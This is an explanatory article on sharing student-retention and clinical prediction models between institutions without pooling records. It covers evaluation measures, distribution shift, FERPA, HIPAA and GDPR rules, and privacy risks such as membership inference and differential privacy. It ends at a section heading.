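# Transferring predictive models between institutions without sharing raw data

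## Using one institution's model at another

A predictive model estimates the probability of an outcome from facts about a person. Colleges use such models to identify first-year students who may leave, so that an adviser can reach them in time, and hospitals use them to identify patients who may deteriorate or return soon after discharge. Building one requires past records with known outcomes. An institution without enough records, or without staff to work on them, may prefer a model that another organisation has built. Privacy rules or commercial interests normally prevent that organisation from sharing its records, so the two institutions must exchange something else, such as the trained model, its predictions or a table of averages.

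Suppose 10% of first-year students at a university leave before their second autumn, while 40% leave at a community college, a public college that offers mainly two-year programmes. The university has trained a model on its own records to estimate each student's probability of leaving, and the college wants to use that model for its own students. The university is then the source institution and the college is the target institution. The raw records, which have one row per student, stay at the institution that holds them.

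Both rates are ordinary for American colleges. According to CC Daily's *Persistence, retention rise again at community colleges*, 79.4% of students who entered public four-year institutions in autumn 2024 were back at the same institution a year later, as were 56.2% of those who entered public two-year colleges. Retention is much higher at selective universities. In the federal report *Undergraduate Retention and Graduation Rates* (NCES, 2022), 96% of full-time students who entered the most selective public universities in 2019 returned the next year, compared with 61% at two-year colleges.

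"Leaving" here means not returning to the same institution, so it includes students who transfer as well as those who drop out. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Black and Hispanic College Freshmen Return for Their Second Year* (2026) reports that, nationally, 69.1% of autumn 2024 entrants were still at their first institution a year later and another 8.0% had moved to a different one. About a quarter of the "leavers" were therefore still in college.

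### Why institutions borrow models, and why they cannot pool records

The shortage of records affects some institutions more than others. *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models* (Gardner, Yu and colleagues, 2023) transferred retention models among four universities, whose training sets ranged from about 1,000 to about 30,000 student records. A thousand records, including 400 students who left, would probably still support a simple model. A college that has just opened or just replaced its record system may have no records, and it must wait a year for the outcomes of each new intake.

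The college may lack staff more than data. In a 2024 survey of the offices that handle colleges' data, the Association for Institutional Research (AIR, 2025) found that 57% rated their own advanced analytics as absent or merely reactive, compared with 13% for basic analytics. The offices had an average of 2.9 full-time staff at public two-year colleges and 5.5 at public four-year ones. The two-year colleges have more staff per student, since the four-year institutions enrol about three times as many people, but building and checking a model takes about as much work for 4,000 students as for 12,000. Staff at the two-year colleges also have other duties, the largest of which is compliance reporting, which AIR put at 24% of their offices' output.

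Colleges buy predictive models from vendors. According to *Selling Student Success*, 89% of respondents to a 2018 survey across three higher-education associations used predictive analytics. Gardner and colleagues name Civitas, Starfish Retention and Hobsons among the sellers of software that identifies at-risk students, and note that these companies do not share the technical details of their models. In *Towards Fair and Privacy-Aware Transfer Learning for Educational Predictive Modeling*, a study of 27 institutions, Yao, Cortez and Yu (2025) write that community colleges, at best, depend on vendors' models with little transparency or local adjustment. A college that buys a model is using one trained on other institutions' data, and may not know which ones.

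ONC, the US government's health information technology office, found that 71% of non-federal hospitals used predictive models within their electronic records in 2024. Of those hospitals, 80% used models from their records vendor and 50% used models they had built themselves. Among independent hospitals, 37% used predictive models, compared with 86% of hospitals that belonged to a larger group.

Institutions could instead pool their records and train a single model on them, but FERPA, the federal law on student records, generally forbids a college to disclose identifiable records without written consent. Gardner and colleagues add that many institutions could not afford even to work out whether a given exchange is lawful and then arrange it.

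### What can cross the boundary

The substitutes for raw records differ in how much they carry. The table runs roughly from least to most.

| What crosses | In the example | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Published institutional facts (contextual statistics) | Each college's size, student mix and completion rate | Choosing a source institution that resembles the target |
| Summary statistics | Mean age among the college's leavers and among its stayers | Estimating the model's accuracy at the college in advance |
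| Code | The university's training program, without data or a trained model | Training a local model by the same recipe; converting records to a common schema, an agreed list of variables and codes |
| Predictions | A probability of leaving for each student at the college | Scoring students without holding the model; with several sources, voting transfer, which averages their probabilities |
| Weights, sent once | A file with the numbers the university's model learned | Direct transfer, which uses the model unchanged; voting transfer; source-free adaptation, which adjusts the model to the college's records without the university's |
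| Weights, sent repeatedly | A model that moves between institutions while it is still learning | Sequential training, cyclical weight transfer, federated learning |

The order is only rough. Code contains no information about individuals, so it belongs at the top on privacy grounds, but a vendor may guard it more closely than a table of averages. Averages over three people can also disclose more than model weights fitted to 20,000 records.

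Some models are available only through a particular system or server (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*). If the university keeps its model on such a server, the college must send its students' details there to get probabilities back, even though the university's own records never leave the university. If the university shares the model's weights instead, the college can run the model on its own computers without sending out any student data.

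Weights can be a very small thing to send. Many retention models are logistic regressions, which compute

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ.

Each x is a fact about the student, such as first-term grades or the number of courses, and the b's are the weights. A model with thirty such facts has 31 numbers, the thirty weights and b₀. The term b₀ sets the general level of the probabilities, and training fits it to the source. A model from the university therefore has the university's 10% built into it.

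Sending weights once takes much less work than federated learning. The university trains its model, sends a file, and is done. In federated learning, many institutions train at the same time. Each computes changes to the model from its own records and sends them to a coordinator, which combines them into one model and sends it back for another round, many times over. Neither approach shares raw records, but federated learning requires every site to run compatible software and keep taking part, and every round releases something new. Gardner and colleagues ruled out federated learning and all other joint training as unrealistic for institutions under FERPA. Each university in their study shared only its finished weights, not its gradients, which are the corrections a training program computes at every step.

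Sequential training falls between these two. One institution trains a model and sends the weights to the next, which continues training on its own records and passes on the updated weights. In cyclical weight transfer, the model goes through the same institutions many times.

### Ranking: the AUC

To judge a borrowed model, the college needs records of past students whose outcomes it knows. The five students below are invented, and two of them left, matching the 40% rate. The last column comes from a local model, which is trained on the college's own past records. Researchers judge borrowed models by comparing them with local ones, although the colleges that most need to borrow may not have a local model.

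| Student | What happened | University's model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | left | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Ben | stayed | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Chloe | left | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Dev | stayed | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Ella | stayed | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the share of leaver-stayer pairs in which the leaver has the higher probability, with a tie counting as half a pair. Here, two leavers and three stayers make six pairs. Ana is above Ben, Dev and Ella, and Chloe is above Dev and Ella but below Ben, so the leaver is higher in five of the six pairs and the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. Medical papers often call the AUC the c statistic.

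Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, would be a poor substitute for AUC. At one of the universities in Gardner and colleagues' study, 98% of students returned, so a model that predicted "stays" for everybody would be 98% accurate but would find no one who needed help. According to the same researchers, published models of first-year dropout reach AUCs between 0.7 and 0.9. Riley and colleagues warn against any universal standard, because an AUC of 0.8 may count as high where strong predictors exist, while 0.6 may count as high where prediction is hard.

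The two models in the table rank the students in the same order. AUC depends only on that order, so both models have the same AUC even though their predicted probabilities are far apart.

### Flagging: threshold, sensitivity and specificity

To decide which students an adviser should call, the college sets a decision threshold, the predicted probability of leaving above which it flags a student. Sensitivity is the share of leavers it flags, and specificity is the share of stayers it does not flag.

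At the common default threshold of 0.5, the university's model flags nobody, so its sensitivity is 0 out of 2 and its specificity is 3 out of 3. The local model at the same threshold flags Ana and Ben, for a sensitivity of 1 out of 2 and a specificity of 2 out of 3. At a threshold of 0.12, the university's model flags Ana, Ben and Chloe, which catches both leavers but leads to one unnecessary call. It missed both leavers at 0.5 only because its probabilities are on a lower scale.

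Yao and colleagues chose the AUC as their main measure because no single threshold suits every institution when student populations differ. Riley and colleagues are wary of sensitivity and specificity because both require a cut-off, whereas the model's output is a probability. Where a decision depends on a cut-off, they advise choosing it beforehand with the people it affects and then calculating net benefit, which weighs the benefit of acting on the right people against the harm of acting on the wrong ones.

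Sensitivity and specificity are easy to misread in the retention literature because they depend on which outcome counts as positive. The example treats leaving as positive, but Gardner and colleagues and Yao and colleagues predict *retention*, so their positive outcome is staying. The AUC is the same either way, because turning every probability p into 1 − p reverses both the ranking and the labels. Sensitivity and specificity, however, swap. When Yao and colleagues report a rise in specificity, they mean that a model caught a larger share of the students who left, which is sensitivity as defined above. At the 0.5 threshold, the university's model has a specificity of zero under their convention and one under the example's.

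### Calibration: are the probabilities right?

Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives 0.2 to a large group of students, about 20% of them should leave. The university's column in the table adds up to 0.8 expected leavers, but two students left. The local column adds up to exactly 2. Riley and colleagues recommend reporting the ratio of observed to expected outcomes, which is ideally 1. For the university's model, it is 2.5.

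Five students are too few to prove anything, since two departures may be bad luck. But at the same ratio, a college with a thousand students would plan support for 160 leavers and face 400. The ranking would still be sound, so a college that called the 200 students at the top of the list would do as well with either model. The errors would matter when the college used the probabilities themselves to set a threshold, draw up a budget or tell a student what the risk is.

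A model's average prediction can also be right while its individual probabilities are wrong. Riley and colleagues took a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack, trained on 2,188 patients from the western United States, and tested it on 38,642 others from the same trial. The AUC was 0.81 and the ratio of observed to expected deaths was 1.01, both good results, but the model overestimated risk for patients with predictions above about 0.2. Among those with predictions over 0.3, the real risk was lower by 0.05 to 0.3. The researchers still thought the model might be useful, because treatment decisions in that setting depend on risks of roughly 0.05 to 0.1, where it was accurate. For a borrowed retention model, too, calibration matters most near the threshold the college will use, and one overall ratio doesn't measure calibration there. Riley and colleagues recommend plotting a smooth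 curve of observed against predicted risk over the whole range.

### The AUC gap

A good AUC for the whole student body can hide a poor one for some students. *Validation of a prediction model for postpartum hospital use*, a test of a model for women who have recently given birth, found slightly weaker ranking among Black, Hispanic, rural and publicly insured patients. Gardner and colleagues measure such differences by the AUC gap. They compute the AUC separately within each group g and take the largest difference between any two:

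AUC gap = max |AUC_g − AUC_g′|.

The four groups combine sex with membership of an underrepresented racial or ethnic minority. If the four AUCs were 0.80, 0.78, 0.75 and 0.70, the gap would be 0.10.

The AUC gap between groups can be zero even if the model ranks every group equally badly, so it should be reported with the overall AUC. The gap is also unreliable when groups are small. If Ana, Dev and Ella are in one group and Ben and Chloe are in the other, the AUC is 1 in the first and 0 in the second, so a single misordered pair makes the gap as large as possible. Because each AUC compares students only with others in their own group, the gap also doesn't show whether the model underestimates the risk of one whole group.

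### Why a good model can fail somewhere else

Distribution shift is any difference between the source's data and the target's. It has three kinds, and the two colleges can serve as an example of each.

The two institutions may have different kinds of students. Suppose most of the university's first-year students are 18 and study full-time, while many of the college's are older, have jobs and take two courses at a time. The university's records contain few students like those at the college, so its model had little chance to learn what such students' records look like before they leave.

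The outcome may be more common at one institution than the other, here 40% against 10%, which is what lowered the probabilities in the university's column. If this were the only difference between the colleges, the AUC would be unaffected, because comparing leavers with stayers does not depend on how many there are of each. But the probabilities would be miscalibrated, and any threshold carried over from the university would no longer work.

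The most damaging difference is in how features relate to the outcome. At the university, students with high grades tend to stay. At the college, some of the strongest students may transfer to a university after a year, and the records count them as leavers. Transfer is common enough for this to matter. According to NCES, 16% of full-time students who entered public two-year colleges in 2017 had moved to another institution within one and a half times the normal length of their programme. The university's model would give these strong students low probabilities of leaving just as they were about to go. Its ranking of students would be wrong, and changing the threshold would not fix it.

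*Validation of a prediction model for postpartum hospital use* lists population make-up, clinical practice and baseline risk among the factors that vary from place to place and may make a model perform worse. Riley and colleagues also expect a model's performance to change in a new setting, because the mix of patients and the effects of the predictors may both differ.

In practice the kinds overlap. At public two-year colleges, 46.6% of part-time entrants return, compared with 65.2% of full-time entrants, according to CC Daily, so a college with more part-time students will have more leavers for that reason alone. Riley and colleagues note that the mix of students also affects the AUC directly. A model ranks a varied student body more accurately than one whose students have similar records, even if its probabilities are right in both places. If the university's model has an AUC of 0.80 at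 the university and 0.72 at the college, some of that drop may be due to the mix of students rather than the model. If the college has its own model, comparing the two on the same students is fairer.

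## What privacy rules require, and what a shared model can reveal

Proposals to exchange models instead of records usually rest on the argument that privacy rules restrict records, but a trained model contains no personal information, so an institution may share it freely. In *Institutionally Distributed Deep Learning Networks*, Chang, Balachandar and colleagues (2017) simulated hospitals that pass a model between them. One reason they gave for this approach was that a model "does not contain any individually-identifiable patient information". Their experiments measured how accurately the models classified images and did not test that statement.

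The argument is partly wrong about both the law and the technology. Privacy rules cover identifying information in any form, and they also allow several ways of sharing records. Some models contain training records in readable form, and others let an observer infer them.

### What FERPA, HIPAA and the GDPR restrict

FERPA applies to schools and colleges that receive money from the US Department of Education. Its regulations define identifiable information broadly, to include names, student numbers and anything else that would let a reasonable person in the school community identify a student with reasonable certainty. So deleting the names from a file may not be enough to de-identify it. If a nursing programme has only one male student over fifty, a row with his sex, age and programme identifies him.

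Written consent from each student is the basic route to disclosure, but it works poorly for a retention model. The model needs data on several years of past students, and the ones who left are the hardest to reach. A model trained on those who replied would learn mostly from students who stayed.

De-identification avoids that problem. The college must remove all identifying information and reasonably conclude that nobody could identify a student from what remains, taking into account its earlier releases and other information people can reasonably obtain. A studies exception also lets a college disclose identifiable records to an organisation that carries out a study on its behalf, if the study aims to develop or validate predictive tests, administer student aid or improve instruction. A written agreement must set the purpose, scope and duration, and the organisation must destroy the records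 when it no longer needs them. Two colleges could perhaps commission a joint retention study this way, if their lawyers accept that predicting departures helps to improve instruction.

The school-official exception covers contractors who do work that the college's employees would otherwise do. The college must keep direct control over how the contractor uses the records, and the contractor may use them only for the purpose for which the college disclosed them. That purpose doesn't obviously include training a product for other colleges. Vendors of at-risk-student software typically work under this exception. The college in the running example would probably need it if it sent student details to the university's server to be scored by the model there.

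*A Privacy-Preserving Framework Using Remote Data Science for Inter-Institutional Student Retention Prediction* (Fields, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that combined two FERPA provisions. Concordia University Wisconsin let researchers from other universities build retention models on its 720 student records without seeing them, by running their code on its own server. It first removed names and other identifiers under FERPA's de-identification rule, and it treated the employee who reviewed the code as a school official with a legitimate educational interest. This is the researchers' own reading of the law, although the project also had approval from an ethics board and oversight from the university's chief information officer. The researchers did not assume that keeping the records on the university's server was enough to protect privacy, so the reviewer also checked every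 result before it left.

HIPAA's Privacy Rule binds health insurers, most healthcare providers and the "business associates" that handle data for them. A hospital may use identifiable records for treatment, payment and its own operations without asking patients, but research normally needs either the patient's authorisation or a waiver from a review board. The rule does not cover de-identified records. A hospital can de-identify records by having an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. Alternatively, it can remove 18 types of identifier, including most geographic areas smaller than a state and all dates more precise than a year, provided it does not know of a way to identify someone from the rest. The second method is simple to apply, but it removes details a model could use, such as the month of admission. For research, a hospital may also share a "limited data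 set", which can keep dates and postcodes, under an agreement that restricts its use.

HIPAA allows a business associate that serves several hospitals to combine their records for analyses that relate to those hospitals' own operations. Vendors of electronic health records are often business associates, which may partly explain why so many hospitals get their predictive models from them.

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Every use of such information, including training a model, needs a legal basis such as consent, a public task or a legitimate interest that people's rights do not override. Health data may be used only if one of a short list of exceptions also applies. An organisation may hand data to a processor, which works on its behalf and has its own legal duties. The law does not cover anonymous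 information.

None of these laws prohibits sending a model as such. They apply if the weights count as information about identifiable people, and neither FERPA nor the Privacy Rule mentions trained models. On a literal reading, a file of weights contains none of HIPAA's 18 identifiers. A hospital could therefore call the file de-identified unless the hospital actually knew how to identify someone from it, though European regulators ask for considerably more.

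### When a model counts as personal data in the EU

In September 2024, Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, whether a finished model always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that it does not always do so. Personal data from the training set may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters, and the law still covers information encoded as numbers if somebody could extract it. Regulators must decide case by case.

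The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant both that somebody extracts personal data about people in the training set from the model itself and that somebody obtains such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that the institution or another person is reasonably likely to use. Both likelihoods must be insignificant for *any* person in the training data, so a low average risk is not enough if a few patients with unusual records remain exposed.

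Whether a model counts as anonymous also depends on who can access it. The EDPB expects regulators to distinguish between an internal model that only employees can use and a public one that an unknown number of people can attack with unknown methods. Evidence of anonymity includes limits on the personal data used in training, training methods that discourage the model from fitting individual cases, differential privacy and tests against known attacks. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered. If an institution cannot document effective measures, a regulator may find that it has failed its duty of accountability, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

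Part of the responsibility falls on the institution that receives the model. If a model retains personal data, the EDPB wants regulators to consider whether the organisation deploying it checked appropriately that the developer had not trained it unlawfully. That check should be more thorough for riskier uses. If the model is truly anonymous, unlawful training should not affect its later use, but the GDPR still applies to the student details that a college enters into it.

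In September 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided a case about whether pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, are still personal data when passed to someone else. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, pseudonymised them, and passed some to the auditing firm Deloitte. Some of the people complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. According to the CJEU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone, because pseudonymisation can effectively prevent people other than the original holder from identifying anyone. But the duty to inform people arises when the holder collects their data, and the court judged it from the holder's perspective. The agency therefore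 had to tell people about the transfer whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

The court was applying the regulation that governs EU institutions, which has the same definition of personal data as the GDPR, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*. The judgment was about written comments, but its reasoning should also apply to models. A set of weights could be personal data for the university, which has records that link the weights to people, and anonymous for a college that has no such records. The university would still have to inform its students, even if the college could not identify them.

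The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted in July, assess anonymity separately from the perspective of each relevant organisation. In one example, a hospital sends coded extracts from patient records to an independent research institute that decides for itself how to use them. Whether the extracts are personal data for the institute depends on the institute's own ability to identify the patients. If the recipient instead works on the hospital's behalf, the hospital's perspective applies to both, so the recipient cannot treat the data as anonymous while the hospital can identify the patients. The same would apply to a company that a group of colleges hires to host their shared model.

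A model posted online faces an even stricter test. The draft cites a case about a press release, in which the court had to consider what investigative journalists could find out because press releases are meant for journalists. By analogy, a university that publishes its model's weights should expect regulators to consider what a skilled attacker could do with them.

Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) reports that the European Data Protection Board, in its draft, warns against treating a contractual ban on re-identification as equivalent to a legal prohibition. The Board also notes that anonymising data for a new purpose needs its own legal basis. A hospital therefore cannot justify training on patient records merely by saying that the resulting model is anonymous. The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026.

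### The proposed change to the EU definition

The EU's definition of personal data may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, one amendment would establish that data are not necessarily personal even if somebody could use them to identify an individual. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU institutions' own use of data, said this amendment would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

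On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed to keep the existing definition. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), the Council would also clarify pseudonymisation and when a person counts as identifiable, and would exempt scientific research from certain obligations. These exemptions might matter more to a hospital consortium than the argument over the definition.

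Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament has a position. Its civil liberties and industry committees produced a joint draft report in June, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). In July, the digital rights group EDRi wrote in *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break* that the draft did not yet cover every issue because the political groups partly disagreed. In late October, the Council was still waiting for Parliament's position. An institution that sends a model in late 2026 should work with the current definition, as the CJEU has interpreted it.

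### Training data inside the model file

Some common types of model store personal information from their training data. The more flexible forms of support vector machine classify a new student by comparing that student with selected students from the training data, so the model file has to include those students' rows. A nearest-neighbour model, which looks up the most similar past students, keeps all the rows. A decision tree sorts students by a series of questions and usually stores, at the end of each branch, how many training students arrived there and how many of them left the institution. If only one student reached the end of a branch, the file contains a description of that student and shows whether they left.

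Fields and colleagues used support vector machines, random forests (which combine many decision trees) and logistic regression. Their arrangement avoided this problem because the models ran where the records were and only reviewed results came out. A college that asked for the model file instead would need to know which type of model it was getting.

The values used to prepare data for training can also contain personal data. Many programs rescale each feature by its smallest and largest values, and the receiving institution needs those values to rescale its own records the same way. For example, the largest value of "age" is the exact age of the oldest student in the training data.

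Logistic regression can reveal the outcomes of people in rare categories, even though it looks like the safest model to share because its file may hold only 31 numbers. If the model is fitted without a penalty on large weights, the predicted probabilities for students in any category with its own weight add up to the number of them who actually left. Suppose a programme had two first-year students and both left. Their probabilities must add up to 2, so each must be 1, and the programme's weight grows until the software stops. Anyone who sees the enormous weight in the file can conclude that everybody in the programme left. Classmates may already know that about two students, but in a hospital model the category might be a rare diagnosis and the outcome death or a psychiatric readmission. A colleague or neighbour who knows who has the diagnosis would then learn something new.

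Regularisation, which penalises large weights, partly obscures what a shared model reveals about individuals in its training data. Merging small categories before training removes most of that information but makes the model slightly cruder.

### Membership inference

In membership inference, an observer who already has someone's details tries to establish whether that person was in the training data. The attack works because models usually fit the cases they trained on better than new ones, so an unusually confident and correct prediction about someone is evidence that they were in the training set. *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Deep Learning for Clinical Data* (Beaulieu-Jones, Finlayson and colleagues, 2018) cites demonstrations from 2015, when the attackers had the model itself, and from 2017, when they could only query it. Keeping a model on a server therefore reduces the risk but does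 not remove it.

Results from Chang and colleagues, who were not studying privacy, give a rough idea of the size of the effect. They divided eye photographs, some showing diabetic eye disease, among four simulated hospitals with 1,500 patients each. The four models, each trained at one hospital, correctly classified an average of 67% of their own training images but only 56% of new ones.

Now imagine an observer who has an image and its true diagnosis, and guesses "this patient was in the training set" whenever the model gets it right. Suppose half the images the observer tries really were in the training set. The guess is correct for the share *a* of the training images that the model classifies correctly, and for the share 1 − *b* of new images that it gets wrong, so the overall success rate is

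(a + 1 − b) / 2 = 1/2 + (a − b) / 2.

With *a* = 0.67 and *b* = 0.56, the observer is right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In the same study, models trained on everyday photographs in 20 categories correctly classified 62% to 67% of training images but only 31% to 32% of new ones. For those models, the same rule would be right about 66% of the time.

These are crude estimates. The training figures probably come from images that the program had randomly rotated and flipped, and a real attacker would use the model's confidence, which usually works better than just checking whether the model was right. Assuming even odds also overstates how sure an attacker could be. If the hospital trained on 1,500 of the 100,000 people in its area, a given resident has a 1.5% chance of being in the data, and a correct classification by one of the eye models would raise that only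 to about 1.8%. But an attack that is barely better than chance overall may still reveal, with near certainty, whether one patient whose record is unlike all the others was in the data, and the EDPB's test applies to that patient too.

The harm from exposing someone's membership in the training data depends on what that membership reveals. Whether a student attended a particular university is often public knowledge. But if a clinic trains a model only on patients treated for addiction, membership reveals that a person was treated for addiction.

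### Reconstruction, and what raises the risk

Reconstruction means recovering the contents of records from released numbers, and it can happen even with simple summary statistics. Suppose the university reports that its 40 leavers had a mean age of 21, then makes a late correction to 41 leavers with a mean age of 21.49. Neither report identifies anyone by itself, but the ages add up to 840 in the first and about 881 in the second, so the extra leaver was 41.

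Weights can also reveal student records when institutions send them repeatedly. In logistic regression, the correction that one student contributes during training is that student's values multiplied by the model's error, so a partner that received an update after every student would receive scaled copies of the records. Averaging the corrections of hundreds of students mixes them together, and sending only the finished weights mixes them further. This is a good privacy reason for Gardner and colleagues' decision to share finished weights and no gradients. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues criticised Chang and colleagues for moving weights between hospitals many times without any protection.

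An attacker can also search for the input that a model associates most strongly with a given answer. For a model that separates healthy from diseased eyes, the result would be something like a typical diseased eye, not a particular patient's. If a category contains only one person, as in face recognition, the result may resemble that person.

How much a shared model can reveal about individuals depends largely on how many parameters, or learned numbers, it has for each person in its training data. The EDPB suggests that institutions document the ratio of training data to parameters. A logistic regression with 31 parameters trained on 20,000 students has about 645 students per parameter, so it can store little about an individual who is not in a tiny category. Chang and colleagues used a 34-layer image network with roughly 21 million parameters, or about 14,000 for each of a hospital's 1,500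 patients. Small sites are riskier because they have fewer people per parameter. Long training runs also add risk because they can lead to overfitting, in which a model fits peculiarities of its training data. In the eye experiment, the gap between training and test accuracy was 2 points for a model that visited each hospital once and 12 points for one that moved on after every pass through a hospital's images. A model trained on the pooled images had a gap of 11 points, so longer training seems a likelier cause than moving between hospitals.

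Sharing a model's predicted probability for each person gives an attacker far more information than sharing its overall accuracy. When a researcher at Georgetown needed row-by-row results from Concordia's data, Concordia added random noise to them before release because of the risk of membership inference. It also suppressed table cells that covered too few students.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces a judgement about particular attacks with a mathematical limit that applies to all of them. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains a record that the other lacks. Let A be a procedure, such as training a model, that includes some randomness. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results,

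Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under differential privacy, when δ (delta) is zero, no result can be more than e^ε times as likely with a person's record as without it. A small ε (epsilon) therefore means that any result is almost as likely either way. The term δ is a small allowance for cases in which the limit does not hold, and researchers normally keep it well below one divided by the number of records.

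By Bayes' rule, the formula implies that seeing the model multiplies any observer's odds that a person was in the data by at most e^ε. If the odds were initially even, the observer's certainty cannot exceed e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 73% for ε = 1 and 99.97% for ε = 8. This limit also depends heavily on the starting probability, as the last column of this table shows.

| ε (with δ = 0) | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
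|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 16.9% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

These figures are upper limits, and real attacks may fall far short of them. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics and Dataset Selection for Private Transfer Learning* (Kovačević, Cyffers and colleagues, 2026) cites recent evidence that even large privacy budgets can protect against reconstruction when the data have many features. But an institution that uses ε = 8 cannot use the formula to prove that membership is secret, because at that level the formula allows an attacker to be nearly certain whether a person's record was in the training data. Any protection has to come from the practical difficulty of the attack.

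To train a model this way, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues computed each patient's correction separately and scaled down any that exceeded a fixed size, so that no patient could have a large influence. They then added random noise to the combined correction before updating the weights. They kept a running count of the ε each hospital had used, and a hospital dropped out of training when it reached the allowed limit. They also applied the method to cyclical training, where the noise protects the weights each time they pass between hospitals.

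The count is necessary because privacy losses add up. Five separate releases at ε = 1 can together amount to ε = 5, which raises the ceiling from 73% to 99.3% for someone starting from even odds. The guarantee also applies per record, and some people have several. If each hospital stay is a separate row, the limit for a patient with three stays is up to 3ε. A student who transferred from the college to the university has records at both, so if each institution releases a model, that student's losses add up even though neither institution exceeded its own limit.

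Differential privacy does not hide general patterns, and it isn't meant to. If the university's model shows that part-time students leave more often, the college can use that pattern to predict whether one of its own part-time students will leave, even though that student never appeared in the university's records. The prediction is information about that student, so the college has to protect it like any other student record.

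### What the noise costs

Adding noise to protect privacy distorts rates for small groups more than for large ones. Suppose a college publishes how many students left, after adding noise in the standard way, which changes the count by 1/ε students on average. At ε = 1, that is one student, which moves the leaving rate by 0.1 percentage points in a class of 1,000 and by 5 points in a group of 20. At ε = 0.1, the errors are 1 point and 50 points, and the figure for the small group is useless.

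Something similar happens during training, because the noise is the same size for everybody. Corrections from a large group of similar students point in the same direction and add up to more than the noise, but those from a small group may not. Limiting the size of each correction makes this worse for unusual students, because the model makes its biggest errors on them and needs big corrections to learn from them. A private model is therefore likely to work least well for the people whose records are easiest to pick out.

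Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues used intensive-care records to measure the overall loss in predictive performance from differential privacy. They predicted deaths in hospital, training on records from up to five hospitals and testing on 20,117 patients from five others. The following AUCs are for pooled records, with and without differential privacy.

| Hospitals in training | Without noise | With noise |
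|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.743 | 0.683 |
| 2 | 0.760 | 0.720 |
| 3 | 0.794 | 0.780 |
| 4 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| 5 | 0.808 | 0.789 |

The loss shrank from 0.060 with one hospital to 0.019 with five, where the researchers reached ε = 2.88 on 27,395 patients. Whether a hospital should accept this loss depends on how well it could do alone. Training on its own records without noise would give it 0.743. Joining one partner under differential privacy would give it 0.720, because the noise would outweigh the benefit of the extra data. Joining two partners would give it 0.780. Kovačević and colleagues study how to predict from summary statistics whether a noisy outside dataset will help.

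The researchers also predicted tumour type from gene activity in 994 breast cancer patients. The private model had AUCs of 0.644, 0.723 and 0.751 with one, two and three sites, compared with 0.657, 0.715 and 0.767 without noise. The private model's higher AUC at two sites is presumably due to chance, which suggests that differences of about 0.01 mean little in a dataset this size. When the three sites trained in turn, the smallest had the weakest privacy guarantee, with ε at 6.11. The study reported no results for separate groups of patients, so it is unknown whether the noise may have caused a gap in AUC between them. The researchers noted that a site with fewer than 100 patients would be hard to learn from under differential privacy.

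Results on retention data have been worse. Fields and colleagues tested synthetic data, which are records that a program generates to resemble real ones. On Faketucky, an artificial public education dataset, models trained on ordinary synthetic records had an accuracy of 0.710, compared with 0.864 for models trained on the original. Recall, the share of positive cases the model found, fell from 0.866 to 0.432. Adding differential privacy at ε = 1 lowered every measure further, and at ε below 1 the models were unusable. The noise also produced some non-numeric values because of how it interacted with the rescaling of features that hardly varied.

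Those results apply only partly to a borrowed model, because the program had to reproduce whole records, which is harder than learning 31 weights, and the original data were not from real students. For its actual collaboration, Concordia stopped trying to make invented records resemble real ones and generated records with only the right columns and ranges. Outside researchers used these to write code, which the university then ran on the real records.

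### Before a model leaves the institution

The common argument fails most clearly in the word "freely", but a simple model needs only modest precautions. The university in the running example has 20,000 records and a logistic regression with 31 numbers. Its staff can merge categories with few students, use regularisation, check that the file contains no training rows and replace the smallest and largest values with round limits. They can also compare the model's accuracy on training students with its accuracy on students it has not seen, since a large gap is a sign of overfitting. After that, adding noise would probably reduce accuracy too much to justify the gain in privacy. However, a hospital that trained a large image network on 300 patients should consider differential privacy, restricted access or not sending the model at all.

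Under restricted access, the model stays on the source university's server and the college can only query it. This protects the university's students better, but it exposes the college's students, whose details must go to the university for scoring. If the university sends the weights instead, the whole risk of leakage falls on its own students, who get no benefit from the exchange.

A university can shut down a server that hosts its model, but it has no reliable way to recall a model file it has shared. The EDPB asks institutions to consider technological developments as well as current methods, and to allow for accidental disclosure. A model that resists every attack known in 2026 may still be on a college's computer when better attacks appear.

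## Applying a borrowed model unchanged

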